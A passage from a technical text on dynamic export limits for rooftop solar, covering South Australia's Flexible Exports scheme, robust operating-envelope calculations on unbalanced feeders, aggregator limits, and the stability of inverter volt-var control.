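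A hosting capacity therefore cannot guarantee that a particular command to a battery is safe. The command's effect depends on which phases the homes are connected to and on the demand and transformer voltage at that moment, all of which the planner assumed or drew at random. If the planner also assumed that households act independently, the random draws may not include the case where an aggregator discharges every battery on the street at once.

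## South Australia: export limits that change with network conditions

South Australia's distribution operator recalculates each participating household's export limit every 15 minutes during the day. This is a dynamic operating envelope in everyday use, and households know it as Flexible Exports. A permanent limit would have to be safe in the sunniest hours of spring, when demand is low, so it would waste capacity for the rest of the year.

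SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes how the scheme began. The company had let every household with solar export up to 5 kW per phase, but its modelling showed that if limits stayed fixed, the network could take an average of only 1.5 kW per household in the long run. It first tested flexible limits on 1,000 Tesla batteries, which could export up to 10 kW instead of 5 kW when the network had spare capacity. In September 2021, it began offering flexible limits to households in congested parts of Adelaide.

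Since July 2023, state rules have required almost every new or upgraded solar system that exports power to accept remote changes to its export limit. The company began a suburb-by-suburb rollout that month and had covered the whole state, including rural areas on single-wire lines, by mid-2025.

### Choosing between a fixed and a flexible limit

According to SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*, a household that installs or upgrades solar panels can choose a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW per phase or a flexible limit that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW. On single-wire lines and at a few other sites with little capacity, the fixed limit and the flexible minimum are both zero.

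During the trial, only 36% of 1,222 applicants chose the flexible limit, mainly because few inverters supported it, but also because some households didn't know about it. When the company surveyed ten households that had chosen the fixed limit, eight said nobody had told them about the alternative, and six of the ten then switched. Take-up rose once state rules made compatible inverters standard. SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* (2025) puts it at over 88%, and 2025 slides put it at 95%. According to the slides, SA Power Networks had approved 27,000 customers for flexible limits, about 8% of the state's 350,000 solar homes. Most of the others keep their older fixed limits, which the operator cannot adjust during the day.

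In the trial, the export limit was 10 kW or the inverter's full capacity 99.4% of the time. If that percentage refers to daylight hours, the operator restricted the average household for about 26 hours a year. One home with an 8.2 kW inverter exported 175 kWh over four days in March, compared with 56 kWh under the fixed limit. If each restriction cut this home's exports to 1.5 kW, it would lose at most 26 h × 6.7 kW = 174 kWh a year, about as much as it exported in those four days.

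Few homes shared the spare capacity during the trial, so these figures are probably better than later customers can expect. SA Power Networks warns that as more customers join, export capacity will fall gradually for most and sharply for a small group.

### From calculation to inverter

A limit reaches a home in the following steps.

1. Software uses weather data to estimate how much each home is consuming and generating, and adds up the results for each of more than 75,000 street transformers.

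2. It compares each total with the largest reverse flow that the transformer's network can take. Suppose a network can take 40 kW, and the homes without flexible limits generate 35 kW and consume 15. They export 20 kW between them, which leaves 20 kW for homes with flexible limits.

3. It divides the spare capacity equally. If four homes have inverters of 3, 5, 8 and 10 kW, each first gets 5 kW. The smallest can use only 3, so the software shares the remaining 2 kW between the two largest. The final limits are 3, 5, 6 and 6 kW.

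4. A server sends out the limits using CSIP-AUS, an Australian version of a Californian communication protocol. The limit applies to the whole site instead of to one device. The message can go straight to the inverter, through a gateway box in the home, or through the manufacturer's cloud service, which translates it into the manufacturer's own format.

5. The inverter or gateway monitors the power leaving the home and reduces solar output to keep it within the limit. It reports measurements back to the operator every five minutes.

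If the messages stop, the home's export limit drops to its minimum, usually 1.5 kW. On one 23 December, a faulty weather reading stopped the software from calculating new limits. It had already issued limits for the next hour, and when these ran out, the homes were limited to 1.5 kW until the software recovered.

In the trial, homes switched to a fallback limit after 30 minutes without receiving a new one. SA Power Networks planned to extend this to four hours for the statewide scheme. The longer wait prevents a brief internet failure from cutting exports. But if the device keeps its last limit in the meantime, a home that loses contact at 9 a.m. with a limit of 10 kW could still export 10 kW at 1 p.m., when the local network may have much less spare capacity.

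The fallback is safe only if the street can take 1.5 kW from every home at once. On the report's first example street, where the transformer is at 243 volts and the cable is thin, six homes on one phase exporting 1.5 kW each would raise their voltage to 252.1 volts. A seventh would raise it to 253.4, above the 253-volt limit that also applies in South Australia.

Inverters were connected to the server for 89.3% of daylight hours, partly because they switch off in weak light. They stayed within their limits in more than 99.97% of five-minute intervals. However, 99.4% of the time, the limit was at least as high as most inverters' maximum output. If every breach happened in the other 0.6%, inverters exceeded up to 5% of the limits that restricted them. The true rate is probably lower, because SA Power Networks attributes almost all breaches above 250 watts to measurement periods that did not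 line up with changes in the limit.

AusNet, an operator in neighbouring Victoria, ran a parallel trial with about 30 homes. The homes exceeded their export limits in 1.4% of intervals, or 0.04% excluding one faulty installation. The average can therefore be low even when one device persistently exceeds its limit, and that device may be enough to push the voltage at neighbouring homes above the voltage limit.

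### Why the household's own software can remain unverified

Each home i has a net export eᵢ and an export limit cᵢ. The operator must show that every voltage stays within the legal range whenever eᵢ ≤ cᵢ at every home, and the equipment in each home must keep eᵢ ≤ cᵢ. If both conditions hold, voltages stay within the legal range whatever any household or aggregator tries to do.

Suppose a home has an export limit of 5 kW, its panels produce 4 kW and its appliances use 1 kW. The home can then export only 2 kW more. If an aggregator tells the battery to discharge at 10 kW, the equipment has to hold the battery to 2 kW or reduce the solar output. The operator's proof doesn't depend on why the aggregator sent the command or how its software works, so it still holds if the aggregator replaces its trading algorithm with a neural network.

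This leaves the verifier much less to check, but the checks must still cover the limiter, its power sensor and any manufacturer's cloud service that relays messages. If an installer fits the sensor backwards, it will register exports as imports. The operator must also show that every combination of exports within the limits is safe, which the next section examines.

The scheme currently limits exports but not imports, so it does not restrict car charging. The state rules exempt battery systems from the requirement to accept remote limits, even those installed together with solar panels. A household that adds only a battery keeps its old export limit unless it asks for a flexible one. Home batteries are spreading quickly, so many of the devices that aggregators most want to control may be in homes whose limits the operator cannot change.

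### Calculating limits without a good model of the street

The simplest way to calculate a limit is to subtract the power already flowing from the transformer's rating and share out the rest. This prevents overloading but ignores voltage, which was the limiting factor on the street in the previous section.

Monitoring one critical customer improves on this. The operator picks the home that usually reaches the voltage limit first and uses past readings to learn how its voltage rises with the reverse flow through the transformer. It then lowers everyone's export limit before that home's voltage gets too high. The method can fail if another home becomes critical, for instance because a neighbour on a different phase installs panels.

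SA Power Networks had few measurements from low-voltage networks, so it used templates. Its engineers modelled some typical networks and worked out how much reverse flow each could take before voltage exceeded the limit. They then matched every other network to a type by features such as line length and construction. A template cannot account for which phase each home on a particular street is connected to.

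The company checked the results using voltages measured at the inverters. It accepted readings of up to 258 volts there, to allow for the wiring inside the home. More than 99.5% of daytime readings were within that limit. Outside one emergency in November 2022, the company found only 20 readings above 258 volts when it had not restricted exports. The test covered only homes in the trial, so it could not detect high voltages at neighbouring homes outside it.

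Nearly every home in Victoria has a smart meter, so voltages can be predicted from meter data without an electrical model. Bassi, Ochoa and colleagues developed a method for doing this for C4NET, an Australian energy research centre, and describe it in *Final Report* (2023). They trained a neural network for each low-voltage network to predict every customer's voltage from the real and reactive power of all the customers. To set an export limit, their software tries different export levels and checks the predicted voltages. It separately compares total demand with the ratings of the transformer and cables.

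Tests on data from more than 690 customers of three operators gave an average error below 1.5 volts in most cases. An error of 1.5 volts is 15% of the headroom on a street with 10 volts of headroom, and individual errors can be larger. A verifier would need a bound on the largest error, particularly when exports are high.

The training data may also be sparsest for high exports. Some customers' power had varied by only a few watts, so the neural network had no evidence of the effect of a 5 kW export from them. Testing such an export gave wrong voltages for every customer on the network. Bassi and colleagues solved this by excluding those customers until their data was more varied. A milder version of the problem could occur wherever a new limit allows exports that a street has never had before. Conformal prediction, described in the Texas section, would not automatically fix it, because the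 new conditions would not be exchangeable with the old ones.

The method gave adequate limits with data from only 20% of customers, although the results depended on which customers' data was missing. Simulations of 52 low-voltage networks in Queensland, published in 2026, suggest a similar threshold, because the error in predicted transformer voltages fell markedly once more than 20% of customers had smart meters. The simulations also compared the share of energy curtailed under three ways of setting limits.

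| Method | Baseline solar | 100% solar uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal timetable | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Model-free, equal limits | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Model-free, optimised limits | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The timetable sets limits in advance from typical generation and demand. It seems to perform better than equal limits at 100% uptake only because it does not account for voltage. Inverters reduce their output when the voltage is high, so the timetable's losses would be greater than the table shows.

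### Who loses exports

The last two rows of the table show that equal limits for all customers waste 0.9 percentage points more energy than optimised limits at baseline, and 4.7 points more at 100% uptake.

The difference arises because exports from the far end of a feeder raise the voltage more. Suppose two homes share a phase and the transformer is at 243 volts. The line has 0.1 ohm of resistance between the transformer and the near home, and another 0.3 ohm between the two homes. With equal limits, each home can export 4.6 kW before the far home reaches 253 volts. To maximise the total, the operator would let the near home export 10 kW and the far home 3.2 kW. Total exports would rise from 9.2 to 13.2 kW, but the far household would lose income because of its position on the feeder.

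An industry working group consulted on this question and found a small majority in favour of equal limits. SA Power Networks adopted equal limits for all flexible customers on a transformer. Owners of large systems can object that they bear most of the cuts. In the earlier example with four homes, the 10 kW inverter loses 4 kW and the 3 kW inverter loses nothing. Reducing every inverter by the same percentage would leave the largest with 7.7 kW and the smallest with 2.3 kW. AusNet instead sets each customer's share according to how constrained their connection is.

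Equal treatment also applies only among customers with flexible limits. A household with an older 5 kW limit keeps it even at noon on the sunniest day, while its neighbour's flexible limit may drop to 1.5 kW. Those who installed solar early keep their share of the network, and nearly all the variation in limits falls on newcomers. Households can hardly judge whether this is fair without knowing their own limits, and in late 2025 the company was still building a tool to show them.

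### Compliance

SA Power Networks' *Consumer Energy Resource Compliance for Small-Embedded Generation 2026* reports that 90% of small sites comply with its requirements, up from about 40% in 2022. The company had reported 94% in late 2025.

It achieved much of this by putting pressure on the firms that sell solar systems, each of which must keep more than 90% of its installations compliant. A firm that falls short receives three warnings, a week apart. The company then blocks the firm's new connection applications, so the firm cannot claim a subsidy for those installations. The share of firms above the threshold rose from 16.5% to 84% by August 2023, but compliance at that stage mainly meant that installers had filed a correct record of the equipment and its settings.

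The checks now include registration, a test at installation of whether the system responds to a limit, and tests of exports at sites with fixed limits. A system that passes at installation can fail later, for instance when a household changes its router. The company was still investigating whether inverters have the right volt-var settings, which control how they respond to voltage.

If each site has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing to comply, the chance that all seven solar homes on a street comply is only 48%. Many failures are harmless, such as a missing form, so the risk to voltages is lower than the risk of non-compliance. But some failures are deliberate. AusNet found that some installers ignored strict export limits.

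### When a retailer also sends commands

Wholesale electricity prices in South Australia are often negative at midday, so retailers want to pay households to stop exporting. An inverter may then receive one limit from the network and another from the retailer. In the Market Active Solar trial, SA Power Networks compared three ways to combine the two limits.

| Where the signals meet | Tested with | Software that must preserve the network's limit |
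|---|---|---|
| The retailer's or aggregator's platform | Tesla, in the earlier battery project | The platform and the device |
| The home or the manufacturer's cloud | AGL | The device or the cloud |
| The network operator's system | Engie | The operator's system and the device |

If the combined limit is always the lower of the two, the retailer can reduce exports but not raise them above what the network allows. The third arrangement is the easiest to verify, because the operator checks the combined limit before sending it. But it gives a regulated monopoly a role in a competitive service, so the operator needed a waiver from the rules that separate monopoly and competitive services. SolarQuotes' *SAPN Market Active Solar Trial Extended* reports that the regulator extended the waiver to the end of 2026 for 100 existing Engie customers.

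The AER's *Proposed notice of decision* (2025) also makes the extension conditional on an analysis of how often the network and the retailer have reason to cut exports at the same time. If these times usually coincide, retailers will already be paying households to reduce exports when the local network has no room for more. But many homes may also resume exporting together when the price recovers, and a limit on each home's power does not control how quickly their combined power changes.

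### The emergency shut-off

In the last quarter of 2025, South Australia's demand reached a record low of minus 263 megawatts, meaning small generators produced more than the state's customers used. The surplus normally flows to Victoria. If the connection fails on a sunny day, the market operator has to reduce generation quickly, and large power stations may have little left to cut. Since September 2020, the state has therefore required new solar systems to have a remote disconnection function, known as an emergency backstop.

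South Australia's main connection to Victoria was down from 13 to 19 November 2022. On three of those days, SA Power Networks set its trial customers' export limits to zero, and their exports stopped. At the market operator's request, it also raised the voltage at its substations to make rooftop solar reduce its output, which pushed many homes above 258 volts. The company deliberately exceeded its local voltage limit to protect the state's supply. A verifier with only the voltage limit in its specification would have prevented it from doing so.

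SA Power Networks tests the shut-off every August. In 2025 it tested 65,000 sites, and 0.6% of those that disconnected failed to reconnect. It gives no figure for sites that failed to disconnect, although in an emergency that failure matters more than a failure to reconnect. *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* (Heynes, 2026) reported that the next test would be on 25 August 2026. *Like a fire drill for the grid* (Parkinson, 2026) describes the shut-off as a blunt but necessary instrument.

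A real emergency followed within three months, when a storm on 19 November 2026 brought down two transmission towers west of Adelaide and cut power to about 30,000 properties at the peak, according to Xinhua's *Major blackout hits South Australia after storm* (2026). *South Australia cuts rooftop solar after storm sparks power outages* (2026) reports that the state then curtailed rooftop solar.

Western Australia, whose main grid has no connection to other states, also allows larger systems in return for remote control. Since May 2026, households have been able to install up to 30 kVA of inverters, according to WA Government's *New requirements for small-scale solar and battery systems*. Their retailer must be able to disconnect a new system remotely, or the household can export no more than 1.5 kW. WA Government's *Requirements for solar and batteries* explains that the fixed limit remains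 partly for sites that cannot maintain a reliable connection.

In December 2026 South Australia eased its strict export limits for large rooftop systems (Hill, 2026, *Export limits eased for big rooftop PV systems*). Batteries now absorb some of the midday surplus, and the state wants more exports during the evening peak. Evening exports will come mostly from batteries, which can all start discharging at once on a retailer's command. An operator that estimates exports from the weather, as South Australia's does, would also need to know what retailers are planning.

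## A Belgian feeder: whether every point inside an envelope is safe

A household with an operating envelope may use any amount of power up to its limit, including none, so the operator must know that the network is safe for every combination of choices its customers could make. The usual calculation checks only two combinations, one with every customer importing at the limit and one with every customer exporting at the limit. De Carvalho and colleagues tested combinations in between, first on a simple two-node feeder and then on a model of a residential feeder in Belgium. On both, voltages fell below their lower limit when some customers used less power than they were allowed.

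### How an idle neighbour can cause a violation

The usual calculation assumes that using less power is always safer. This can be wrong on an unbalanced feeder, because power drawn on one phase can raise the voltage on another. If the calculation relies on that rise to set a limit for customers on the second phase, the limit is safe only while customers on the first phase keep drawing power.

The two-node feeder is a 4,160-volt line about 1.5 km long. The existing loads on phases a, b and c are 300, 250 and 400 kW. With these loads, the voltage is 0.988 p.u. on phase b and 0.960 p.u. on phase c, which is close to the lower limit of 0.95. Only customers on phases b and c can draw more power.

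The linear model makes this problem small enough to solve by hand. Let b and c be the extra power on the two phases in kilowatts. With the standard impedances for this type of line, the lower voltage limits become approximately

Phase b: b + 0.76c ≤ 657

Phase c: c − 1.2b ≤ 203

The minus sign is there because an extra kilowatt on phase b raises the squared voltage on phase c, by 1.2 times as much as an extra kilowatt on phase c lowers it. The largest total that satisfies both limits is 781 kW, with 263 kW on phase b and 518 kW on phase c. Phase c gets almost twice as much as phase b, although its voltage starts much closer to the limit. If the customers on phase b then draw nothing, phase c can safely take only 203 kW, but its customers are still allowed to draw 518 kW.

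De Carvalho and colleagues got 778 kW from their own linear calculation and 755 kW from the full equations. They then simulated the 755 kW result with phase c drawing its full allowance.

| Power drawn on phase b | Voltage on phase c |
|---|---|
| All of its allowance | 0.950 |
| Half | 0.937 |
| None | 0.924 |

On a 230-volt supply, 0.924 would be about 6 volts below the limit. No customer in this simulation exceeded an import limit.

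Giving every customer the same limit reduces the problem. Liu, Braslavsky and Mahdavi (2023), in *Linear OPF-based Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes with Uncertainties in Unbalanced Distribution Networks*, say that equal limits can make even the usual calculation robust enough. South Australia's operator shares capacity equally among its flexible customers. But on the two-node feeder, equal limits would still allow 373 kW on each phase, well above the 203 kW that phase c can take when phase b is idle.

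### The robust linear program

A robust envelope has to keep voltages within their limits for every combination of customers' power use between zero and their full allowances. There are infinitely many combinations, but in a linear model only the worst case for each voltage matters. For a voltage that might fall too low, the worst case is when every customer whose power use lowers it draws their full allowance and every customer whose power use raises it draws nothing.

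De Carvalho and colleagues therefore split the matrix R, which gives the effect of each customer's power on each squared voltage, into its positive entries R⁺ and its negative entries R⁻. The conditions become

R⁺p ≤ Ê and R⁻p ≥ Ě

where p lists the import limits, Ê is how much further each squared voltage may fall, and Ě is a negative number whose size is how much it may rise. The problem remains a linear program of the same size, with no need to list combinations of customers.

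In the two-node example, the first condition removes the term −1.2b. Phase c may then draw 203 kW and phase b 503 kW, a total of about 705 kW (the published figure is 703 kW). The robust limits reduce the total by only 10%, but they move most of the remaining capacity from phase c to phase b.

These limits are safe at every point in the linear model, but not on the simulated feeder. With phase b idle, the voltage on phase c fell to 0.944, and with both phases at their limits, phase b fell to 0.943. The linear model leaves out line losses, which lower the voltage further when customers import. De Carvalho and colleagues suggest recalculating the linear model around successive operating points to reduce the error. When they replaced the linear model with the full equations in the robust calculation, the total import limit dropped to 455 kW, 40% less than the usual 755 kW. Phase c then stayed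 at 0.950 even with phase b idle.

Liu and Braslavsky (2022), in *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes for DER Integration in Unbalanced Distribution Networks*, had already built envelopes with the same kind of guarantee. In a linear model, the set of safe combinations has flat sides, and independent limits for each customer form a box. The whole box is safe if every corner is, but with 30 customers a box has more than a billion corners. Liu and Braslavsky avoid checking them by fitting the largest possible ellipsoid into the safe set, placing a box inside it, and then expanding the box until it reaches the constraints.

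Liu and Braslavsky tested the method on a real Australian feeder with 87 customers, 30 of whom had flexible limits. When half of the 30 were importing and half exporting, random combinations within the robust limits caused no violations, while the usual limits caused large ones. When all 30 were importing, the robust limits also led to small violations, again because of errors in the linear model. On a synthetic network with 116 flexible customers, the calculation took over 11 minutes, which is too long for the five-minute updates to export limits used in some Australian trials. Liu and Braslavsky say that a large network might have to update its limits every 15 or 30 minutes, or hourly, instead.

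These robust limits also depend on the operator knowing the line impedances and the demand of customers without flexible limits. Liu, Braslavsky and Mahdavi showed how to allow for errors in either the impedances or the demand, but allowing for both at once is generally intractable because the model multiplies them together. Their method does not cover customers who use less than their limit, so an operator would have to combine it with a robust envelope.

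### Results on the Belgian feeder

The Belgian feeder has 20 nodes and 15 homes. De Carvalho and colleagues used real consumption data and gave each home 5 kW of solar panels, a 5 kW battery and a 2.7 kW car charger that can also export power. They chose a period of high demand, with little capacity to spare. The lower voltage limit was 0.90 p.u., or 207 volts.

The last two columns of the table show what happened when homes on phases a and b imported at their limits and homes on phase c used none of their allowance.

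| Calculation | Total import limit | Total export limit | Violations with phase c idle | Lowest voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, linear | 57.3 kW | 107.5 kW | 16 | 0.850 |
| Robust, linear | 42.6 kW | 79.6 kW | 10 | 0.896 |
| Usual, full equations | 54.0 kW | 111.2 kW | 12 | 0.858 |
| Robust, full equations | 31.1 kW | 56.2 kW | 0 | 0.919 |

With the usual limits from the full equations, the lowest voltage was exactly 0.900 when every home imported at its limit. When phase c went idle, the lowest voltage fell to 0.858, or about 197 volts. A random mix of imports, with no phase idle, also produced 12 violations. The robust linear limits caused 10 violations, but these were much milder, with the lowest voltage about 1 volt below the allowed minimum.

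The robust limits from the full equations prevented every violation in these tests, but they cut import capacity by 42% and export capacity by about half. The average import limit per home fell from 3.6 to 2.1 kW, which is less than one of the car chargers needs. Some of this reduction may be unnecessary, because the lowest voltage in the three import tests was 0.914, well above the limit of 0.90, although an untested combination might come closer.

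### Why seven cases are not a proof

With the full equations, splitting the coefficients no longer works, because the effect of one home's power depends on what the others are doing. De Carvalho and colleagues instead chose seven cases in which the homes on each phase are either all at their limits or all idle. These are all the combinations for three phases except the one in which every home is idle. They solved the problem once for each case and kept the most cautious limits, which took 1.8 seconds in total.

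The seven cases are a sensible choice because, in the linear model, the worst case is always one of them as long as the coupling between each pair of phases has the same sign along the whole feeder. In the full equations, the worst case could be one in which only some of the homes on a phase are active. Fifteen homes, each either idle or at its limit, give 32,768 combinations, of which the calculations cover seven. The final limits may also combine results from several of these calculations, so they may never have been tested together. De Carvalho and colleagues call the method a heuristic and accept that other dangerous cases might exist.

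Testing all 32,768 corners would still not prove that every point inside is safe. The safe set in the full equations can curve inwards, so a box can have safe corners and an unsafe point between them. In *Facet-offset Polytope Expansion for Dynamic Operating Envelopes of Aggregated Distribution Grid Resources*, Chen, Jhala and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own envelopes, which they build by checking corners with the full equations. They also drew 10,000 random operating points for three devices on a 123-node feeder and found no unsafe point inside any envelope. But the box they tested contained only 0.32% of the safe points, which is at most 32 points. With no failures among 32 random points, as much as 9% of the box could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence.

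A deliberate search for the worst case is a stronger test than random sampling. Jalilian, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge*, calculated envelopes with a linear three-phase model, then used the full equations to search for the combination of permitted choices that would raise or lower the voltage at each node the most. The worst violation they found was 0.0013 p.u., or 0.3 volts on a 230-volt supply. An operator could tighten the voltage limits by slightly more than this before calculating the envelopes. That would still not prove the envelopes safe, because the solver can stop at a combination that is worse than similar ones when a very different combination is worse still.

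A proof has to cover all the points at once. Suppose a home draws a power P of up to 5 kW through a resistance of 0.4 ohm from a transformer at 230 volts. Its voltage V must satisfy

V = 230 − 0.4P / V

If we put any voltage from 220 to 230 and any permitted P into the right-hand side, the result is at most 230 and at least 230 − 0.4 × 5,000 / 220 = 220.9. The right-hand side therefore turns every voltage in the range into a voltage in the same range. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it must leave at least one voltage unchanged, and that voltage solves the equation. This proves that every permitted P has a solution between 220 and 230 volts, without testing any particular value of P.

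*Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same theorem to certify whole sets of generator outputs with the full equations, for any error in demand up to a stated bound. The certificate also holds while generators move from one output to the next. In tests on standard systems with 39 and 118 nodes, all 160 such transitions stayed within the limits. These are transmission systems, which Zhu models as balanced and with a fixed, known topology. Chen and colleagues note that fixed-point methods can guarantee that an envelope is safe but often make it much too small. One reason is that the bounds may add together worst cases that cannot happen at the same time.

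### Limits for aggregators instead of homes

Independent limits waste capacity because each customer's limit has to be safe whatever the others do. *Network-secure aggregator operating regions with flexible dispatch envelopes in unbalanced systems* (Russell, Scott and Iria, 2026) proposes giving each aggregator a joint limit on all the devices it controls. For every network constraint, the operator divides the spare capacity among the aggregators, and each must keep the combined effect of its devices within its share.

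On the two-node feeder, an aggregator with customers on both phases could receive the condition c ≤ 203 + 1.2b itself. It could then draw the full 781 kW, provided it reduced phase c whenever phase b drew less. If different aggregators served the two phases, the one on phase c could again draw only 203 kW, because the one on phase b might leave all its devices idle.

Russell and colleagues tested the method on a standard European low-voltage feeder with demand and solar data from Canberra. The aggregators received about as much capacity as under the usual calculation, and much more than under robust limits for each home. Simulations in which aggregators divided power randomly among their customers supported the method's security. The guarantee relies on linear voltage constraints, and the simulations assume that the neutral is perfectly earthed everywhere. On a street where the neutral is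 earthed only at some points, its voltage can rise, which changes how the phases affect one another.

Some customers will not belong to an aggregator, so Jalilian and colleagues combine joint limits for coordinated customers with separate limits for everyone else. Coordinating 30% of customers increased the total range of permitted power by about 25% on the European test feeder. On a larger feeder with 124 connection points, coordinating 20 customers increased it by about 43%.

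The extra capacity depends on the aggregator's software and communications. If the aggregator on the two-node feeder loses contact with its batteries on phase b and they stop charging, it has to cut phase c from 518 to 203 kW. A limiter in each home cannot make this cut alone, because the safe amount depends on other homes. In South Australia, the operator can leave the aggregator's software unverified because each home has its own limit. With joint limits, a verifier would have to check that software as well.

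### Accepting some risk

An operator can also recover capacity by accepting a small chance of a violation. A chance-constrained envelope must satisfy the network limits with at least a chosen probability. Suppose customers on phase b of the two-node feeder draw at least 100 kW 95% of the time. If the operator accepted a 5% risk of a violation, it could let phase c draw 203 + 1.2 × 100 = 323 kW. But it would have to lower the limit on phase b to 411 kW, so the total would rise only from 705 to 734 kW.

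The 95% is a prediction about behaviour, and it could fail if an aggregator told every battery on phase b to stop charging when the price rose. *Probabilistic Constraint Construction for Network-safe Load Coordination* (2023) addresses part of this problem by letting a utility restrict the commands an aggregator may send to a group of thermostat-controlled devices. Its method searches for the loosest restriction that keeps the network safe with high probability.

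Quessongo, Gebbran and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty*, argue that envelopes would be far too conservative if they had to keep voltages within the permitted range in every case. They propose that operators instead set a risk budget, which limits how often voltages may leave that range and how often they may stay outside it for three hours or more. They test an envelope by simulating many days with different weather, demand and forecast errors, letting batteries and solar curtailment respond, and calculating the voltages with the full equations.

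The researchers tested five options, which allocated between 60 and 80% of the available export capacity. All five met the budget, so they chose 80% and tested it on 1,000 new simulated days. There were no voltage violations, but 32.8% of the days needed emergency cuts in demand to stay within the limits. In a second set of 1,000 days, weighted towards the most difficult conditions, 73.2% needed them. The network was therefore safe only if those cuts worked. Because even the largest option caused no violations, the study does not show how much capacity an operator would gain by tolerating a few.

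Quessongo and colleagues say that their method does not provide a formal chance-constrained guarantee and that its results depend on the assumed probabilities. They used a balanced 33-node feeder, on which an idle phase cannot affect the voltage on another phase. They say that testing the method on an unbalanced feeder is a necessary next step.

A risk budget can also leave a few customers with most of the violations. A 33-node feeder has 33 × 24 = 792 node-hours in a day. A budget of 0.1% would allow about 0.8 node-hours a day outside the limits, or about 290 a year, and these could all be at the same node. The separate limit on violations of three hours or more would not protect a household whose voltage was too low for one hour on most evenings.

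## Default inverter voltage settings: when local control is provably stable

An operating envelope works only if the operator calculates it and the message reaches the home. Inverters can also correct the voltage on their own, by measuring it at their terminals and adjusting their power within seconds. But neighbouring inverters all affect the voltage they react to, and if they react too strongly, it swings up and down instead of settling. Control engineers have proved that this cannot happen if a certain condition holds, and an operator can check that condition even with poor records of the wiring.

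### The default curves

IEEE 1547-2018, the American standard for connecting DERs, defines a volt-var curve, which sets an inverter's reactive power according to the voltage it measures. The 2003 version prohibited distributed generators from regulating voltage, according to NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives*. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules for Inverter-Interfaced Distributed Energy Resources* (Murzakhanov, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the default settings for Category B, which suits areas with a lot of solar and frequent large swings in output. The table applies these settings to a 5 kVA inverter on a 230-volt supply.

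| Voltage (p.u.) | Voltage (volts) | Reactive power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or less | 211.6 or less | Injects 2.2 kvar |
| 0.98 to 1.02 | 225.4 to 234.6 | None |
| 1.05 | 241.5 | Absorbs 1.1 kvar |
| 1.08 or more | 248.4 or more | Absorbs 2.2 kvar |

The curve is a straight line between these points. The flat part around the nominal voltage, called the deadband, keeps the inverter from reacting to small voltage changes. The curve is flat again above 1.08 p.u. because the inverter has reached its reactive power limit, 44% of its rating. On the sloping parts, reactive power changes by 44% of the rating as voltage changes by 6% of nominal, so the slope is 0.44 / 0.06 = 7.3.

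A volt-watt curve reduces real power when the voltage is high. Slides by ESIG, an association of power system engineers, recommend starting the reduction above 1.06 p.u. as a backstop, with the Category B volt-var curve providing most of the voltage control. ESIG prefers standard settings partly because they reduce confusion. The Pennsylvania utility PPL Electric instead calculates a separate volt-var curve for each site from the inverter's size, location and local voltage history, according to the utility's *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines*.

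### How inverters overcorrect together

Suppose several 5 kVA inverters connect to one phase at the same point, and a line with 0.05 ohm of reactance links them to a fixed-voltage source. Each kvar they absorb lowers their voltage by 0.05 × 1,000 / 230 = 0.22 volts. On the sloping part of the curve, each inverter absorbs 2.2 / 13.8 = 0.16 kvar more for every extra volt. A one-volt rise therefore makes each inverter lower the voltage by about 0.035 volts, so its loop gain is about 0.035. Twenty inverters have a combined loop gain of 0.69, and 35 have 1.21.

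Suppose the sun comes out and exports push the voltage to 249 volts. Each inverter measures the voltage once a second and immediately moves to the matching point on its curve.

| Seconds | Voltage with 20 inverters | Voltage with 35 inverters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 249.0 | 249.0 |
| 1 | 239.4 | 232.3 |
| 2 | 245.6 | 249.0 |
| 3 | 241.3 | 232.3 |
| 4 | 244.3 | 249.0 |
| Eventually | 243.1 | Still alternating |

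With 35 inverters, the first correction lowers the voltage by 17 volts, into the deadband. Every inverter then stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage returns to 249 volts. At 241.1 volts, the reactive power set by the curve would hold the line at that same voltage, but the inverters never settle there. With 20 inverters, each overshoot is smaller than the last.

The combined loop gain reaches its limit of 1 with about 29 inverters. On a low-voltage street, the voltage usually reaches its legal limit with far fewer. If the line's resistance is 0.075 ohm, 1.5 times its reactance, 11 of these inverters at full output raise the voltage from 243 volts to the British maximum of 253, even while each absorbs 2.2 kvar. Because long lines are more prone to volt-var instability, *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) recommends gentler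 slopes on rural networks, especially towards the end of a feeder, and warns against using one slope everywhere.

### Deriving the stability condition

For a whole feeder, let v list the voltages at the inverters and q their reactive power, both in per unit. The linear model is

v = Xq + c

where c contains the effects of demand, solar output and the source voltage. The entry Xᵢⱼ is the total reactance of the lines that inverters i and j share on their routes back to the source, so no entry is negative. At each step, inverter j sets its reactive power from its last voltage reading, using a curve that never rises and whose slope is at most αⱼ.

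Take any two sets of voltages, v and w. The reactive power of inverter j differs between them by at most αⱼ|vⱼ − wⱼ|, and the flat parts of the curve only make the difference smaller. One step later, the voltages at inverter i therefore differ by at most

Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ αⱼ |vⱼ − wⱼ|

If Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ αⱼ is no more than some g < 1 at every inverter, the largest difference shrinks by at least the factor g at each step. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the voltages then converge to a single resting point from any start. When all the slopes equal α, the condition is

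α × ‖X‖ < 1

where the norm ‖X‖ is the largest row sum of X. In physical terms, if every inverter's reading rose by one volt, their combined response would have to lower the voltage by less than one volt at every inverter.

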